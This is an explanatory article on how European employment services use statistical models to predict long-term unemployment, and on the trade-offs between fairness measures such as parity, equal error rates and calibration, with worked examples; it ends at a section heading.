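# Fairness in algorithmic profiling of the long-term unemployed by European employment services

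## How employment services predict long-term unemployment

A public employment service is the state body that registers jobseekers, advises them, and assigns training and other support. Many of these services now use a statistical model to estimate at registration how likely a jobseeker is to become long-term unemployed, which usually means being out of work for more than twelve months. The United States and Australia had such systems running by 1998, and several European countries followed. The services use the estimate to help decide who gets support first and how much. The models are trained on the records of past jobseekers, in labour markets where women, migrants, older people and disabled people have often found it harder to get work. Researchers, courts and the services have therefore argued over whether the predictions, and the support based on them, treat these groups fairly.

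Employment services sort jobseekers because they have too few caseworkers to give everyone the same attention. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, put the European Union average at around 150 clients per caseworker, while the International Labour Organization recommends 100. The average in Greece was 665 in May 2024, according to *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Training courses and hiring subsidies are also expensive. Some countries spend as much as 0.6 per cent of gross domestic product on such programmes, and part of that money goes to people who would have found a job anyway, which economists call deadweight.

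Employment services want to identify people heading for long-term unemployment early because waiting and helping everybody both have drawbacks. A service could avoid most deadweight by waiting a year and then helping whoever remained, but by then long unemployment is already damaging people's health, finances and later careers. Long unemployment is also costly for the state, as *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out in a study of how agencies ration scarce programmes. If a service instead helped everybody intensively from the first day, most of the effort would go to people who were not heading for long-term unemployment. In the German records used in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which run from 1975 to 2017, about 15 per cent of unemployment spells last longer than twelve months.

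### Rules, caseworkers and models

Profiling means sorting jobseekers by their expected difficulty in finding work. In *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019) distinguish profiling by fixed rules, by caseworkers' judgement and by a statistical model.

Until October 2018, VDAB, the employment service of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, used age to decide how soon to contact jobseekers. It aimed to reach those under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. The rule was easy to understand, but it reflected a political priority rather than the risk of long-term unemployment. A young person in Flanders was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling, yet the older person waited longer. Poland used a more complex rule, which added up points for a jobseeker's circumstances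 and for answers to an online questionnaire about readiness and motivation.

Germany has relied on caseworkers. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes how, until 2017, caseworkers at the employment agency placed each person in one of six client profiles. Three were for people the caseworker expected to need more than a year to find work, and those people got special support. The agency has since dropped the profiles, but its caseworkers still estimate each person's chances of finding work and how long the search will take.

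Few studies have compared caseworkers' predictions with a model's. Desiere and colleagues report two, from Switzerland and Sweden. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated how long new jobseekers would stay unemployed. On average they underestimated the duration, and they placed too many people in the middle range of 150 to 200 days. The model made the same mistakes to a lesser degree and was right in about 60 per cent of cases. In Sweden, the model identified more of the people who became long-term unemployed than the caseworkers did, but it also flagged a large number who soon found work. Counting both kinds of error, the model and the caseworkers performed about equally well. Both tests had limitations. The Swiss data stopped at 150 days, so the researchers had to estimate the length of longer spells, and the Swedish caseworkers may already have seen the model's output.

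Profiling estimates how hard a person's job search will be. Choosing a programme to shorten that search is a separate task, called targeting, and it requires evidence about the effect of each programme on each kind of person. A risk score contains no such evidence. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) stresses that the score shows neither why a person is at risk nor what would help. Two people may have the same score, one because they speak little of the local language and the other because they have a bad back, and a language course would not help the second. When the OECD surveyed employment services in 2023, 78 per cent had a profiling tool, but only 34 per cent had a tool for choosing programmes.

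### One jobseeker, from registration to service

Ana, an invented jobseeker, is 53 and has just lost her job in a warehouse. When she registers, the employment service already has her date of birth, address and work history, which includes an earlier spell of unemployment. She tells it about her vocational certificate and the kinds of job she wants. In this example, the service uses logistic regression, the most common technique in the 2019 comparison by Desiere and colleagues. The model, whose weights are also invented, starts from a base value of −1.2. It adds 0.9 because Ana is over 50, 0.6 for the earlier spell of unemployment and 0.4 because her region has few vacancies, then subtracts 0.3 for the certificate, which gives a total, z, of 0.4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts this total into a 0.60 probability of long-term unemployment, so her risk score is 60 per cent. Someone with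 none of these traits would score 23 per cent.

Statisticians obtain the weights by fitting the formula to records of past jobseekers with known outcomes. If people over 50 in those records stayed unemployed more often than younger people with the same history, age gets a positive weight, even if the cause was employers' prejudice. Some services instead use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of questions about the jobseeker. A random forest has no single weight for age that someone could look up.

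A service can use the score by setting a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, Ana falls into the high-risk group and a caseworker invites her to an interview within weeks. If it is 65 per cent, she gets access to online job search and, if she is still out of work, an interview after six months. A service can also rank everyone by score and work down the list until the places run out. Gallagher and Griffin report, based on informal information, that services typically set the cut-off to flag more than 30 per cent of jobseekers, and often as many as half, so that their caseworkers and programmes stay in use.

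Whether being flagged as high-risk helps a jobseeker depends on what the service does next. In the Netherlands, jobseekers rated high-risk get an early interview. Under the Austrian design, people with the poorest chances of finding work went to outside providers, while the middle group got most of the service's own programmes. Flagged jobseekers may also face compulsory courses and stricter conditions on their benefits.

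### Right and wrong predictions

A year later, the service can check its prediction against what happened. The British Department for Work and Pensions tested Australia's profiling instrument this way by scoring 1,085 unemployed people and following them for twelve months. Gallagher and Griffin give these results for a cut-off that flags the top 30 per cent of scores.

| | Stayed unemployed (91 people) | Found work (994 people) |
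|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Rightly flagged: 64 | Wrongly flagged: 262 |
| Not flagged | Missed: 27 | Rightly not flagged: 732 |

Of the 994 people who found work, 262 were flagged, so the wrongly flagged rate is 26 per cent. Of the 91 who stayed unemployed, 27 were not flagged, so the missed rate is 30 per cent. Flagging only the top 8 per cent of scores lowers the wrongly flagged rate to 6 per cent but raises the missed rate to 68 per cent.

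Accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, does not reflect this trade-off. It rises from 73 per cent at the wide cut-off to 89 per cent at the narrow one, even though the narrow one misses two thirds of the people the service wants to find, and it would reach 92 per cent if the model flagged nobody.

At the wide cut-off, 20 per cent of the people flagged became long-term unemployed, against about 8 per cent of the whole group. A caseworker who saw the people flagged would therefore meet more than twice as many in real need as one who picked names at random. That may well justify an hour's interview, though probably not a six-month course. Gallagher and Griffin's conclusion that the tool is "operationally useless", because the service would work with four people who needed no help for each one who did, therefore seems too harsh. The British government doubted the model's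 accuracy and never introduced it.

Papers differ in which result they call "positive", and a reader who misses this will read their findings backwards. For Gallagher and Griffin, a positive is a prediction of long-term unemployment, so a "false positive" is a wrongly flagged person. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2025), a study of the Austrian model by Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, a positive is a prediction of re-employment, so a "false positive" is someone who became long-term unemployed but wasn't flagged. Here "flagged" always means that the model predicts long-term unemployment, whatever term the original study used.

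### The European systems compared

The best-documented system still in use is that of VDAB, the Flemish employment service. A prototype used "click data", a record of what jobseekers looked at on VDAB's website, to gauge how hard they were searching. VDAB left these data out of the final version because they were incomplete, according to the OECD, but the model still uses more than 400 characteristics. VDAB's *Werkzoekendenbericht augustus 2026* (2026), its monthly report on jobseekers, confirms that every day the model recalculates each person's chance of finding work within six months. A lower score means a higher risk. People who score below 35 per cent get the highest priority, as do those who cannot be scored because data are missing, and everyone else gets support as capacity allows.

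In September 2025, 54 per cent of unemployed jobseekers were in that priority group, meaning they had a less than 35 per cent chance of finding work or a health or welfare problem that had to be addressed first (VDAB, 2025). The count includes people who have been out of work for years, so the share among new registrants is probably lower. But if the group includes close to half of clients, caseworkers still have to make many of the decisions about whom to help first.

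The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that covers events as late as November 2024, also lists Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal as users of statistical profiling. Most of the design details below, and the status of the Danish and Swedish tools, come from the 2019 comparison by Desiere and colleagues, which has no entry for Portugal.

| Country | Data | Outcome predicted | What the result decides | Status |
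|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | Administrative records, over 400 characteristics | Work within 6 months | Whom caseworkers contact first | Running in August 2026 |
| Netherlands | Online questionnaire of about 20 items, since revised | Unemployment beyond 12 months | Early interview, or online services for up to 6 months | In use in late 2024 or after |
| Ireland | Questionnaire with the benefit claim, administrative records | Work within 12 months | Personal meeting soon after registration, or after 6 months | In use in late 2024 or after |
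| Denmark | Online questionnaire, administrative records | Unemployment beyond 26 weeks | Nothing automatic; advice to caseworkers | In use in 2019 |
| Sweden | Administrative records | Unemployment beyond 6 months | Nothing automatic; advice on early support | In use in 2019 |
| Austria | Administrative records | 3 months' work within 7, and 6 months' work within 24 | One of three service groups | Prohibited in 2020, then in the courts |
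| Poland | Registration data and questionnaire, turned into points | No statistical prediction | Client group | Ended in 2019 |
| Germany | Interview | Time to a new job, as the caseworker judges it | Amount of support | Caseworker-based in 2021 |

It is uncertain how widely these systems use artificial intelligence. The OECD's 2023 survey found that roughly one in six employment services used it in their profiling tools. A later European Commission release, which The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* summarises, gives 63 per cent for European services. Growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two surveys also cover different countries, and some services may count an ordinary regression as AI.

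### How accurate the models are

In the 2019 comparison, the services reported accuracies from just over 60 per cent in Denmark to as high as 86 per cent in Ireland. The Flemish service reported 67 per cent, the Dutch 70, and the Austrian 80 to 85. Estonia has since reported 95 per cent for a tool that uses about 60 variables, including health, benefits and local vacancies.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the services' models. Gallagher and Griffin found no explanation from the services of how they calculated them, and some outcomes are easier to guess than others. Van Landeghem and colleagues found that, for the Flemish six-month outcome, a lottery would classify 50.2 per cent of jobseekers correctly, a simple selection rule 58 per cent and VDAB's model 66 per cent. In the German records, flagging nobody would be correct 85 per cent of the time, because only 15 per cent of spells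 pass twelve months. The Flemish model's 66 per cent is still the greater achievement, because it improves on both the lottery and the simple rule. Reported figures may also not hold for particular groups. Achterhold and colleagues applied the Austrian model to young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30 per cent of them.

A more sophisticated technique would not improve accuracy much. Tests by the British department and by VDAB found ordinary regression about as accurate as machine learning, although van Landeghem and colleagues rate machine learning somewhat higher. More detailed data about each person would help more, and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* also expects improvement to come from such data rather than from a larger number of records. Even so, when researchers in Germany added personality traits, expectations and job-search behaviour to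 the usual administrative data, the full model reached only about 65 per cent. Any such system will keep making errors on this scale for the foreseeable future, so it matters a great deal which people those errors affect.

### Few studies of fairness

Haug (2022) carried out the first systematic review of research on these systems, *Structuring the scattered literature on algorithmic profiling in the case of unemployment*, and found an emerging field divided into four strands that belong to separate disciplines. Very little of this research measures fairness on real data. Achterhold and colleagues name only four earlier empirical studies of how profiling models treat different groups of jobseekers, one using Flemish data, two German and one Swiss. Their own study uses Austrian data. They suggest that one reason for the shortage is that detailed employment histories are hard to obtain and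 researchers rarely get access to the systems.

Related questions have received no more attention. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which deals with assigning Swiss jobseekers to programmes, describes research on the fairness of such assignments as limited. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, conducted with the agency's cooperation. Junquera and Kern (2024), who had access to the Catalan employment service's records, knew of only two studies, one for Belgium and one for Germany, that compare a model's predictions with those of the rules or caseworkers used in the same country. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether a model that treats a group badly is worse for that group than the procedure it replaced.

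## What the models are trained to predict

Comparing a model with the caseworkers or rules it replaced requires counting errors, and what counts as an error depends on the definition of success. A person who takes a two-month job and then registers again has found work by one definition but not by another. The employment service chooses the definition before statisticians fit the model, and so decides whose difficulties count as a need for help.

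### How the definitions differ

VDAB's model in Flanders estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. Kern, Bach and colleagues built experimental models from German records to predict unemployment lasting more than twelve months. AMAS, the Austrian employment service's model, predicted whether jobseekers would meet two employment targets. According to Achterhold and colleagues, the short-term target was at least 90 days of employment in the seven months after registration, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within 24 months. Only unsubsidised work counted, according to *Selecting the Suitable Job Quality Items in Profiling and Job Matching Algorithms* (Brebion and Leschke, 2020), a report for HECAT, an EU-funded research project on digital tools for jobseekers. People with more than a 66 per cent chance of meeting the short-term target formed the group with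 good prospects. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of meeting the long-term target went to outside providers, and everyone else formed the middle group.

These definitions give different results for three invented jobseekers. The example assumes that a part-time job counts the same as a full-time one and that the Austrian service adds up days of work across jobs. A service could treat either point differently.

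Bruno registers in October, when the summer season ends. He works for 80 days at a ski resort from mid-December, and finds another 80-day job every summer and winter after that. Carla wants a job that fits school hours. She finds a half-time one after eight months and keeps it. David falls ill two months after registering, spends sixteen months on sick leave, and starts a permanent job twenty months after he registered.

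| | Work within 6 months (Flanders) | No more than 12 months unemployed (Germany) | 90 days of work in 7 months (Austria) | 180 days of work in 24 months (Austria) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno, seasonal worker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla, seeking part-time work | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| David, on long sick leave | No | Depends on how the register treats sick leave | No | No |

Bruno is a success under the Flemish and German definitions. A model trained on many records like his would give similar people a low risk score, and they would wait for help each time they came back. The Austrian model would probably put them in the middle group, which got most of the service's own programmes, because they tend to fail the short test and pass the long one. But if the long test requires a single job of more than six months, as Brebion and Leschke describe it, Bruno would fail that too, and people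 like him could end up with the outside providers.

If sick leave ends a spell of unemployment, David had two spells of two months each, one before his illness and one after, and never became long-term unemployed. If it does not, he had a single spell of twenty months. Real data contain the same ambiguity. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023) uses Swedish records in which a spell ends when a person finds a job or leaves the register for any other reason, and its main analysis counts both as finding a job. A model trained on such data could underestimate the risk for people in poor health. The Swedish model still captured some of this risk, as it predicted a higher risk of staying unemployed for people who had spent more days on disability insurance.

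### Choosing the time limit

Employment services have seldom given reasons for their time limits. Brebion and Leschke found a clear reason in the United States, where the limit matched the six months after which unemployment benefits ran out. The Irish developers said they used twelve months because policy was concerned with long-term unemployment, which they defined as twelve months. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), which documents the Austrian model, says only that the developers and the employment service chose the outcome together. In 2019 the Austrian Ombudsman asked for a better justification, calling the definition "purely a matter of labour market policy decisions" and pointing out that a different one would put different people in the high-risk group.

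It is less certain how different those people would be. The Irish team fitted models for 6, 12 and 15 months and got similar accuracy from each, but some of the weights changed. Good English clearly lowered the risk of being unemployed beyond 6 and 15 months, but not beyond 12, so the differences may be partly chance. A 2014 study by Arni and colleagues, summarised by Brebion and Leschke, found a more plausible pattern. Family situation and personality mattered more for predicting unemployment beyond 12 months, while expectations and job-search behaviour mattered more at 6. A service that moves its limit from 6 months to 12 may therefore give more weight to whether a jobseeker has children.

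Swedish evidence suggests that the length of the prediction period matters little for the overall ranking of jobseekers. Mueller and Spinnewijn trained models on outcomes at three, six and twelve months, and all three were about equally good at predicting who would leave unemployment within six months. But every version counted any exit as a success, even into a job that lasted a few weeks. Requiring the job to last, as Austria did, is a bigger change, and it is the one that affects Bruno's ranking.

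### Short jobs, bad jobs and other goals

Most models count any job as a success, whatever its length or quality, which is the HECAT researchers' main objection. People who alternate between short jobs and unemployment get a low risk score, although they may have more in common with the long-term unemployed than with people who find steady work. Brebion and Leschke report that in Slovenia, where the project tested its own tool, insecure work is a particular problem for young people and migrants. If so, such a model will understate how much help these groups need.

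The OECD considered this objection in 2002. It found that people unemployed in December 1995 had only an eighth of their months of unemployment, over the four years around that date, outside the spell they were in at that date. It concluded that services could reasonably concentrate on long single spells. Brebion and Leschke reply that movement in and out of short jobs has increased a great deal since then, so the figure no longer justifies this focus. They suggest predicting stable work instead, for example a job that outlasts the legal maximum for a fixed-term contract.

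Job quality is harder to predict than duration. The HECAT list of what makes a good job has 24 items, including pay, type of contract, health and safety, working hours and distance from home. Official registers usually hold pay, contract type and the length of each job, so a service could include a minimum duration or wage in the outcome using data it already has. The usual defence of the simpler outcome, that registers record employment reliably and quality poorly, is therefore only partly true. Registers contain nothing on how much control people have over their work or whether they find it meaningful. For these items a service would have to use the occupation's average from a survey, and the main European survey had only about 1,600 respondents in Slovenia in 2015. Employment records also have gaps. Someone who works informally appears unemployed, and a service may send that person on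 an expensive course.

Jobseekers also differ in what they consider a good job. Carla would turn down a well-paid full-time post, and a young person may prefer an apprenticeship to a permanent contract. Brébion and Leschke would let each jobseeker decide. That works well for a search tool, but a predictive model has to be trained on one definition of a good job for everyone in its data. The project seems to have run into this difficulty. In 2020 it planned to predict the chance of leaving unemployment for a good job. *Sustainable labour market integration* (Brébion and Leschke, 2022) instead describes a platform that estimates how long a person will stay on the unemployment register and separately shows job opportunities based on their preferences. It does not sort anyone into groups. The team evaluated the platform in two rounds of fieldwork at Slovenian employment offices, according to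 the *HECAT Public Report on collected data during pilot including benchmarking* (2023).

Employment of any kind may be the wrong goal for some clients. Naja Holten Møller, Thomas Hildebrandt and Irina Shklovski reached this conclusion after studying Danish job centres, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*. People become unemployed through illness, bereavement or divorce as well as through lack of skills. For the most vulnerable, the researchers suggest, "a quick clarification of time frames" may be a better aim than a job. In his second month of unemployment, David had little use for a prediction of when he would next work. He needed to know how long his sick leave could last and what would happen afterwards. The researchers' objection would apply even to a model that predicted employment perfectly. However, they base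 their argument on ethics and the views of job consultants, and do not show that clients do better when a service pursues the other aim.

### The effect of past support

Whatever outcome a service chooses, its records show what happened to people after it had tried to help them. This can distort the scores of the groups the service helped most. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 jobseekers who speak little of the local language would become long-term unemployed without help, and that a language course lowers the figure to 20. Caseworkers send 75 of the 100 on the course. Fifteen of those 75 become long-term unemployed, as do 10 of the 25 who do not take the course. The records therefore show a long-term unemployment rate of 25 per cent.

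A model trained on these records gives the next 100 such people a risk score of about 25 per cent. If the cut-off is 30 per cent, the model does not flag them and they lose their priority for the course. Without the course, 40 of them stay unemployed. When the service later retrains the model on this second group, the score for similar people rises to 40 per cent and they regain priority, but the second group has already missed the course.

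The distortion is smaller when the support has little effect. If the course lowered the rate only from 40 to 38 per cent, the records would show 38.5 per cent, and the group would stay well above the cut-off. According to Brebion and Leschke, the evidence on whether such programmes get people into work is mixed.

A small average effect may still hide a large effect on the people profiling is meant to find. In a German experiment that Brebion and Leschke describe, Altmann and colleagues gave jobseekers a brochure about job search and the consequences of long unemployment. The brochure markedly improved the employment prospects of people at high risk of long-term unemployment but had no measurable effect on the rest. Support can also distort the records in the opposite direction. People on a long course often stop applying for jobs until it ends, which economists call a lock-in effect. When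 outcomes are measured over six months, a course that helps participants later makes similar people look harder to place.

The remedy is to predict the risk of long-term unemployment without support. Among people with the same characteristics, let p be the share who got support, r₀ the group's long-term unemployment rate without support and r₁ its rate with support. An ordinary model estimates (1 − p) × r₀ + p × r₁, which in the example is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 per cent, but the service needs r₀, which is 40 per cent.

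To estimate r₀, a statistician needs dated records of who received which support, and enough similar people who received none. The records must also contain whatever led caseworkers to choose one person over another, which is the hardest requirement to meet. If caseworkers gave course places to the most motivated applicants and nobody recorded motivation, the people left without a course would do worse than the whole group would have done without one, and the estimate of r₀ would be too high. Allocating scarce places by lottery would solve that problem.

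Deleting everyone who got support from the data is not enough, because many people miss a course only by finding a job before it starts. Those who remain in the data therefore look more employable than the group really is. Mueller and Spinnewijn tried a version of this, leaving out spells in which a programme began within the first six months, and their model predicted about as well as before. That is mildly reassuring, but most Swedish programmes started after a year or more of unemployment, too late to affect a six-month outcome, and the overall result could hide a change for one small group.

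### How far long-term unemployment is predictable

Mueller and Spinnewijn used unusually rich data on more than seven million Swedish unemployment spells between 1992 and 2016, including income, past employers, benefits and, for some people, wealth and intelligence test scores. Their main model covers people aged 25 to 54 who registered in 2006 and predicts who will leave unemployment within six months. They tested it on spells kept out of the training data. R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, depended heavily on the input data.

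| Data in the model | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, family and citizenship | 0.057 |
| The same, plus migration history | 0.078 |
| The same, plus labour income | 0.086 |
| The same, plus employment history | 0.129 |
| All the regular data | 0.136 |

Each of the middle rows adds one kind of data to the first row. Employment history, which includes earlier unemployment and time on disability insurance, more than doubles the model's predictive power, and most of the gain comes from the year before registration. Once the model has this history, almost all other data is redundant. Previous occupation raises R-squared by about 5 per cent and detailed data on wealth by 1 per cent, while intelligence scores and union membership add nothing. Brébion and Leschke argue that services should not use personal data with little explanatory power, because the loss of privacy brings no gain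 in accuracy. By that standard, a service has no good reason to collect data on wealth or intelligence for profiling.

An R-squared of 0.136 is less poor than it looks, because no model can get close to 1 when the outcome is a yes or a no. If people's true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a model that knew each of them exactly would reach only 0.33. Given one person who left unemployment within six months and one who did not, the Swedish model assigns the better chance to the person who left 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The fifth of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk had nearly twice the average risk. Since 30 per cent of all jobseekers were still unemployed after six months, roughly four in ten of this high-risk group would have left unemployment by then.

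The predictions were also about right within groups defined by sex, citizenship, education and income. This is good evidence that a model with full histories need not be systematically wrong about these groups, if one accepts its definition of success. When Mueller and Spinnewijn no longer counted leaving for education or for unknown reasons as finding a job, R-squared fell to 0.117, so the model was somewhat better at predicting who would leave the register than who would find work.

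Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people that the registers do not record. Mueller and Spinnewijn compared repeated unemployment spells of the same person and estimated that these hidden differences are about half as large as the ones their model picks up. Mental health may be one of them. Adding a measure of it raised R-squared by 23 per cent in a survey sample, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A caseworker might notice a mental health problem in conversation, but few people would want it in a government scoring system.

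### Missing work histories

Because employment history matters so much, predictions are worse for people with no recorded history. A country's registers usually contain nothing about a migrant's work before arrival, so a nurse with fifteen years' experience abroad and a person who has never had a job may have the same empty record. The model can then use only characteristics such as age, sex, education and citizenship, and it gives both people roughly the average score for those who share them. It wrongly flags the nurse if that average is above the cut-off, and misses the person who has never worked if it is below.

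The Swedish results suggest that the problem shrinks quickly, since one year of history provides most of the benefit. That should help migrants who have been in the country for a year or two. It is less clear whether the young benefit, because Mueller and Spinnewijn's data exclude everyone under 25. School leavers have little history, and holiday jobs and internships may do little to predict their chances of steady work.

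If a service enters zero for the years missing from migrants' work histories, they look as if they had never worked and their risk scores rise. If it enters the national average, it treats them as having had a typical local career, and people who need help may lose their priority. Achterhold and colleagues describe how the Austrian developers built separate versions of their model for people with incomplete data, such as immigrants, and for people with fragmented histories, such as young adults. This avoids filling in missing years with assumed values, but the information is still missing. VDAB gives top priority to anyone it cannot score, so the nurse may get an interview she did not need, but the person who has never worked gets one too.

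## Measures of group fairness and the Flemish evidence

If a model wrongly flags many migrants with good careers behind them, migrants will be wrongly flagged at a higher rate than people with local careers. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap makes a model unfair. They mainly use three statistical measures of fairness, and a model that satisfies one usually violates the others.

### The three measures

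Take two groups of jobseekers, A and B. Statistical parity holds if the model flags an equal share of each:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

The bar stands for "among", so the left side is the share of group A that the model flags. The measure doesn't take into account what happened to these people later. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. It suits profiling less well because, if more people in group B need help, flagging equal shares leaves more of that group's need unmet.

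Equal error rates take the later outcome into account. The wrongly flagged rate must be the same in both groups, and so must the missed rate:

P(flagged | found work, A) = P(flagged | found work, B)

P(not flagged | stayed unemployed, A) = P(not flagged | stayed unemployed, B)

The idea is that two people whose job search ended the same way should have had the same chance of a correct classification. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue for a similar condition in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If job-finders in one group get higher risk scores than those in the other, the job-finders with the higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

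Calibration compares people with the same score. For every score s:

P(stayed unemployed | score s, A) = P(stayed unemployed | score s, B)

Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version in which the share must also match the score, so that 60 per cent of people with a risk score of 60 per cent stay unemployed. If a score of 60 per cent meant a true risk of 70 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other, a caseworker who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

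Which fairness measure seems natural depends partly on a person's role. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues, using the example of hiring, that employers care more about whether a favourable prediction is equally reliable in both groups, while applicants care more about error rates. In an employment service, a caseworker wants to know what a score means, while a jobseeker who will soon find work anyway wants to know how likely the model is to misclassify them.

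### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 600 people in group A and 400 in group B find work. The model scores each person's chance of finding work as either 70 or 30 per cent. It is calibrated, so in both groups 70 per cent of the people with the higher score find work, as do 30 per cent of those with the lower score. These totals require 750 members of group A to have the higher score and 250 the lower, with the numbers reversed in group B.

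The service flags everyone with a 30 per cent chance of finding work. In group A it flags 250 people, 75 of whom find work, so the wrongly flagged rate is 75 out of the 600 who find work, or 12.5 per cent. In group B it flags 750 people, 225 of whom find work, so the rate is 225 out of 400, or 56.25 per cent. The missed rate is 56.25 per cent in group A, where the service overlooks 225 of the 400 people who stay unemployed, and 12.5 per cent in group B, where it overlooks 75 of 600.

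The scores mean the same in both groups and the service applied one cut-off to everyone, yet people in group B who found a job were four and a half times as likely to have been wrongly flagged as those in the other group. The service could change this by selecting the people to flag separately within each group. The table compares three ways of flagging a total of 1,000 people across both groups.

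| Group A / group B | One cut-off for all | Equal shares flagged | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 250 / 750 | 500 / 500 | 478 / 522 |
| Wrongly flagged rate | 12.5% / 56.25% | 41.7% / 37.5% | 39.1% / 39.1% |
| Missed rate | 56.25% / 12.5% | 37.5% / 41.7% | 39.1% / 39.1% |
| Share of the flagged who stay unemployed | 70% / 70% | 50% / 70% | 51% / 70% |
| People misclassified, both groups together | 600 | 800 | 783 |

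To equalise the error rates, the service has to flag 228 members of group A, chosen at random, who have a 70 per cent chance of work. To keep the total flagged at 1,000, it must leave out 228 members of group B who have a 30 per cent chance. As a result, it misclassifies 183 more people than before.

Chouldechova shows with a short formula that the conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of its flagged members who stay unemployed, and m its missed rate. Then:

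wrongly flagged rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

The formula follows from counting people. The model rightly flags a share p × (1 − m) of the group, and for each person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − v) / v others. Multiplying these and dividing by the share of job-finders, 1 − p, gives the wrongly flagged rate. In group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.4375, or 12.5 per cent. If v is the same in both groups and p is not, the two groups cannot have both the same wrongly flagged rate and the same missed rate. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* notes an exception for a model that never wrongly flags anyone.

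Moving a common cut-off up or down does not close the gap between the groups' error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with 20,000 people in two equal groups, a calibrated score, and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which the gap remained at every cut-off.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. They compare average scores instead of error rates. Their two conditions are that people who stay unemployed have the same average risk score in both groups, and that people who find work do too. A score can meet both conditions and also be calibrated only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

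The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. If the scores match the outcomes, a group's average risk score equals its base rate, p. That average is also a mixture of x, the average score of those who stay unemployed, and y, the average score of those who find work:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the left side is undefined. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a caseworker who estimates each client's chances.

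In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) add a third measure, statistical parity, applied to the whole range of scores. When base rates differ, any two of the three measures conflict. Parity and equal error rates are compatible only if the score contains no information about the outcome, and equal error rates and calibration only if the score predicts the outcome perfectly. Parity and calibration are never compatible, because calibrated scores have to reflect the different base rates. Researchers studying educational and employment tests described similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

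The question arose again in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a tool with equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

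### How large the gaps have to be

An employment service does not need exact equality, so the size of the unavoidable gap matters more than its existence. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate that size for any score that is right on average across the whole population. They take a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in scores among people with the same outcome and in outcomes among people with the same score. This sum always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people who stay unemployed and its share of the people who find work. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for staying unemployed and 0 for finding work.

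In the example, the mean squared error is 0.21. Group B makes up 60 per cent of those who stay unemployed and 40 per cent of those who find work, a difference of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives a total of 0.042. If a better model gave everyone either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of work, the mean squared error would drop to 0.09 and the total to 0.018. The wrongly flagged rates would become 6 and 16 per cent, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 44 percentage points to 9. On this account, more accurate prediction reduces unfairness overall, although it can widen a particular gap. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total, so a service would still have to check each one.

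This is only modestly reassuring for profiling, because models of long-term unemployment predict far less well than the improved model in the example, and more advanced techniques have made their predictions only slightly better.

Another way round the theorem is to separate the score from the decision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates only in the decisions based on them. They also set out when suitable scores exist. The last column of the table above is a crude example. The scores remain calibrated, but a flag now indicates a 51 per cent risk in group A and a 70 per cent risk in group B. A jobseeker in group B who wanted help but lost a place to someone with much better prospects would be unlikely to consider this a solution.

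### Which errors do harm

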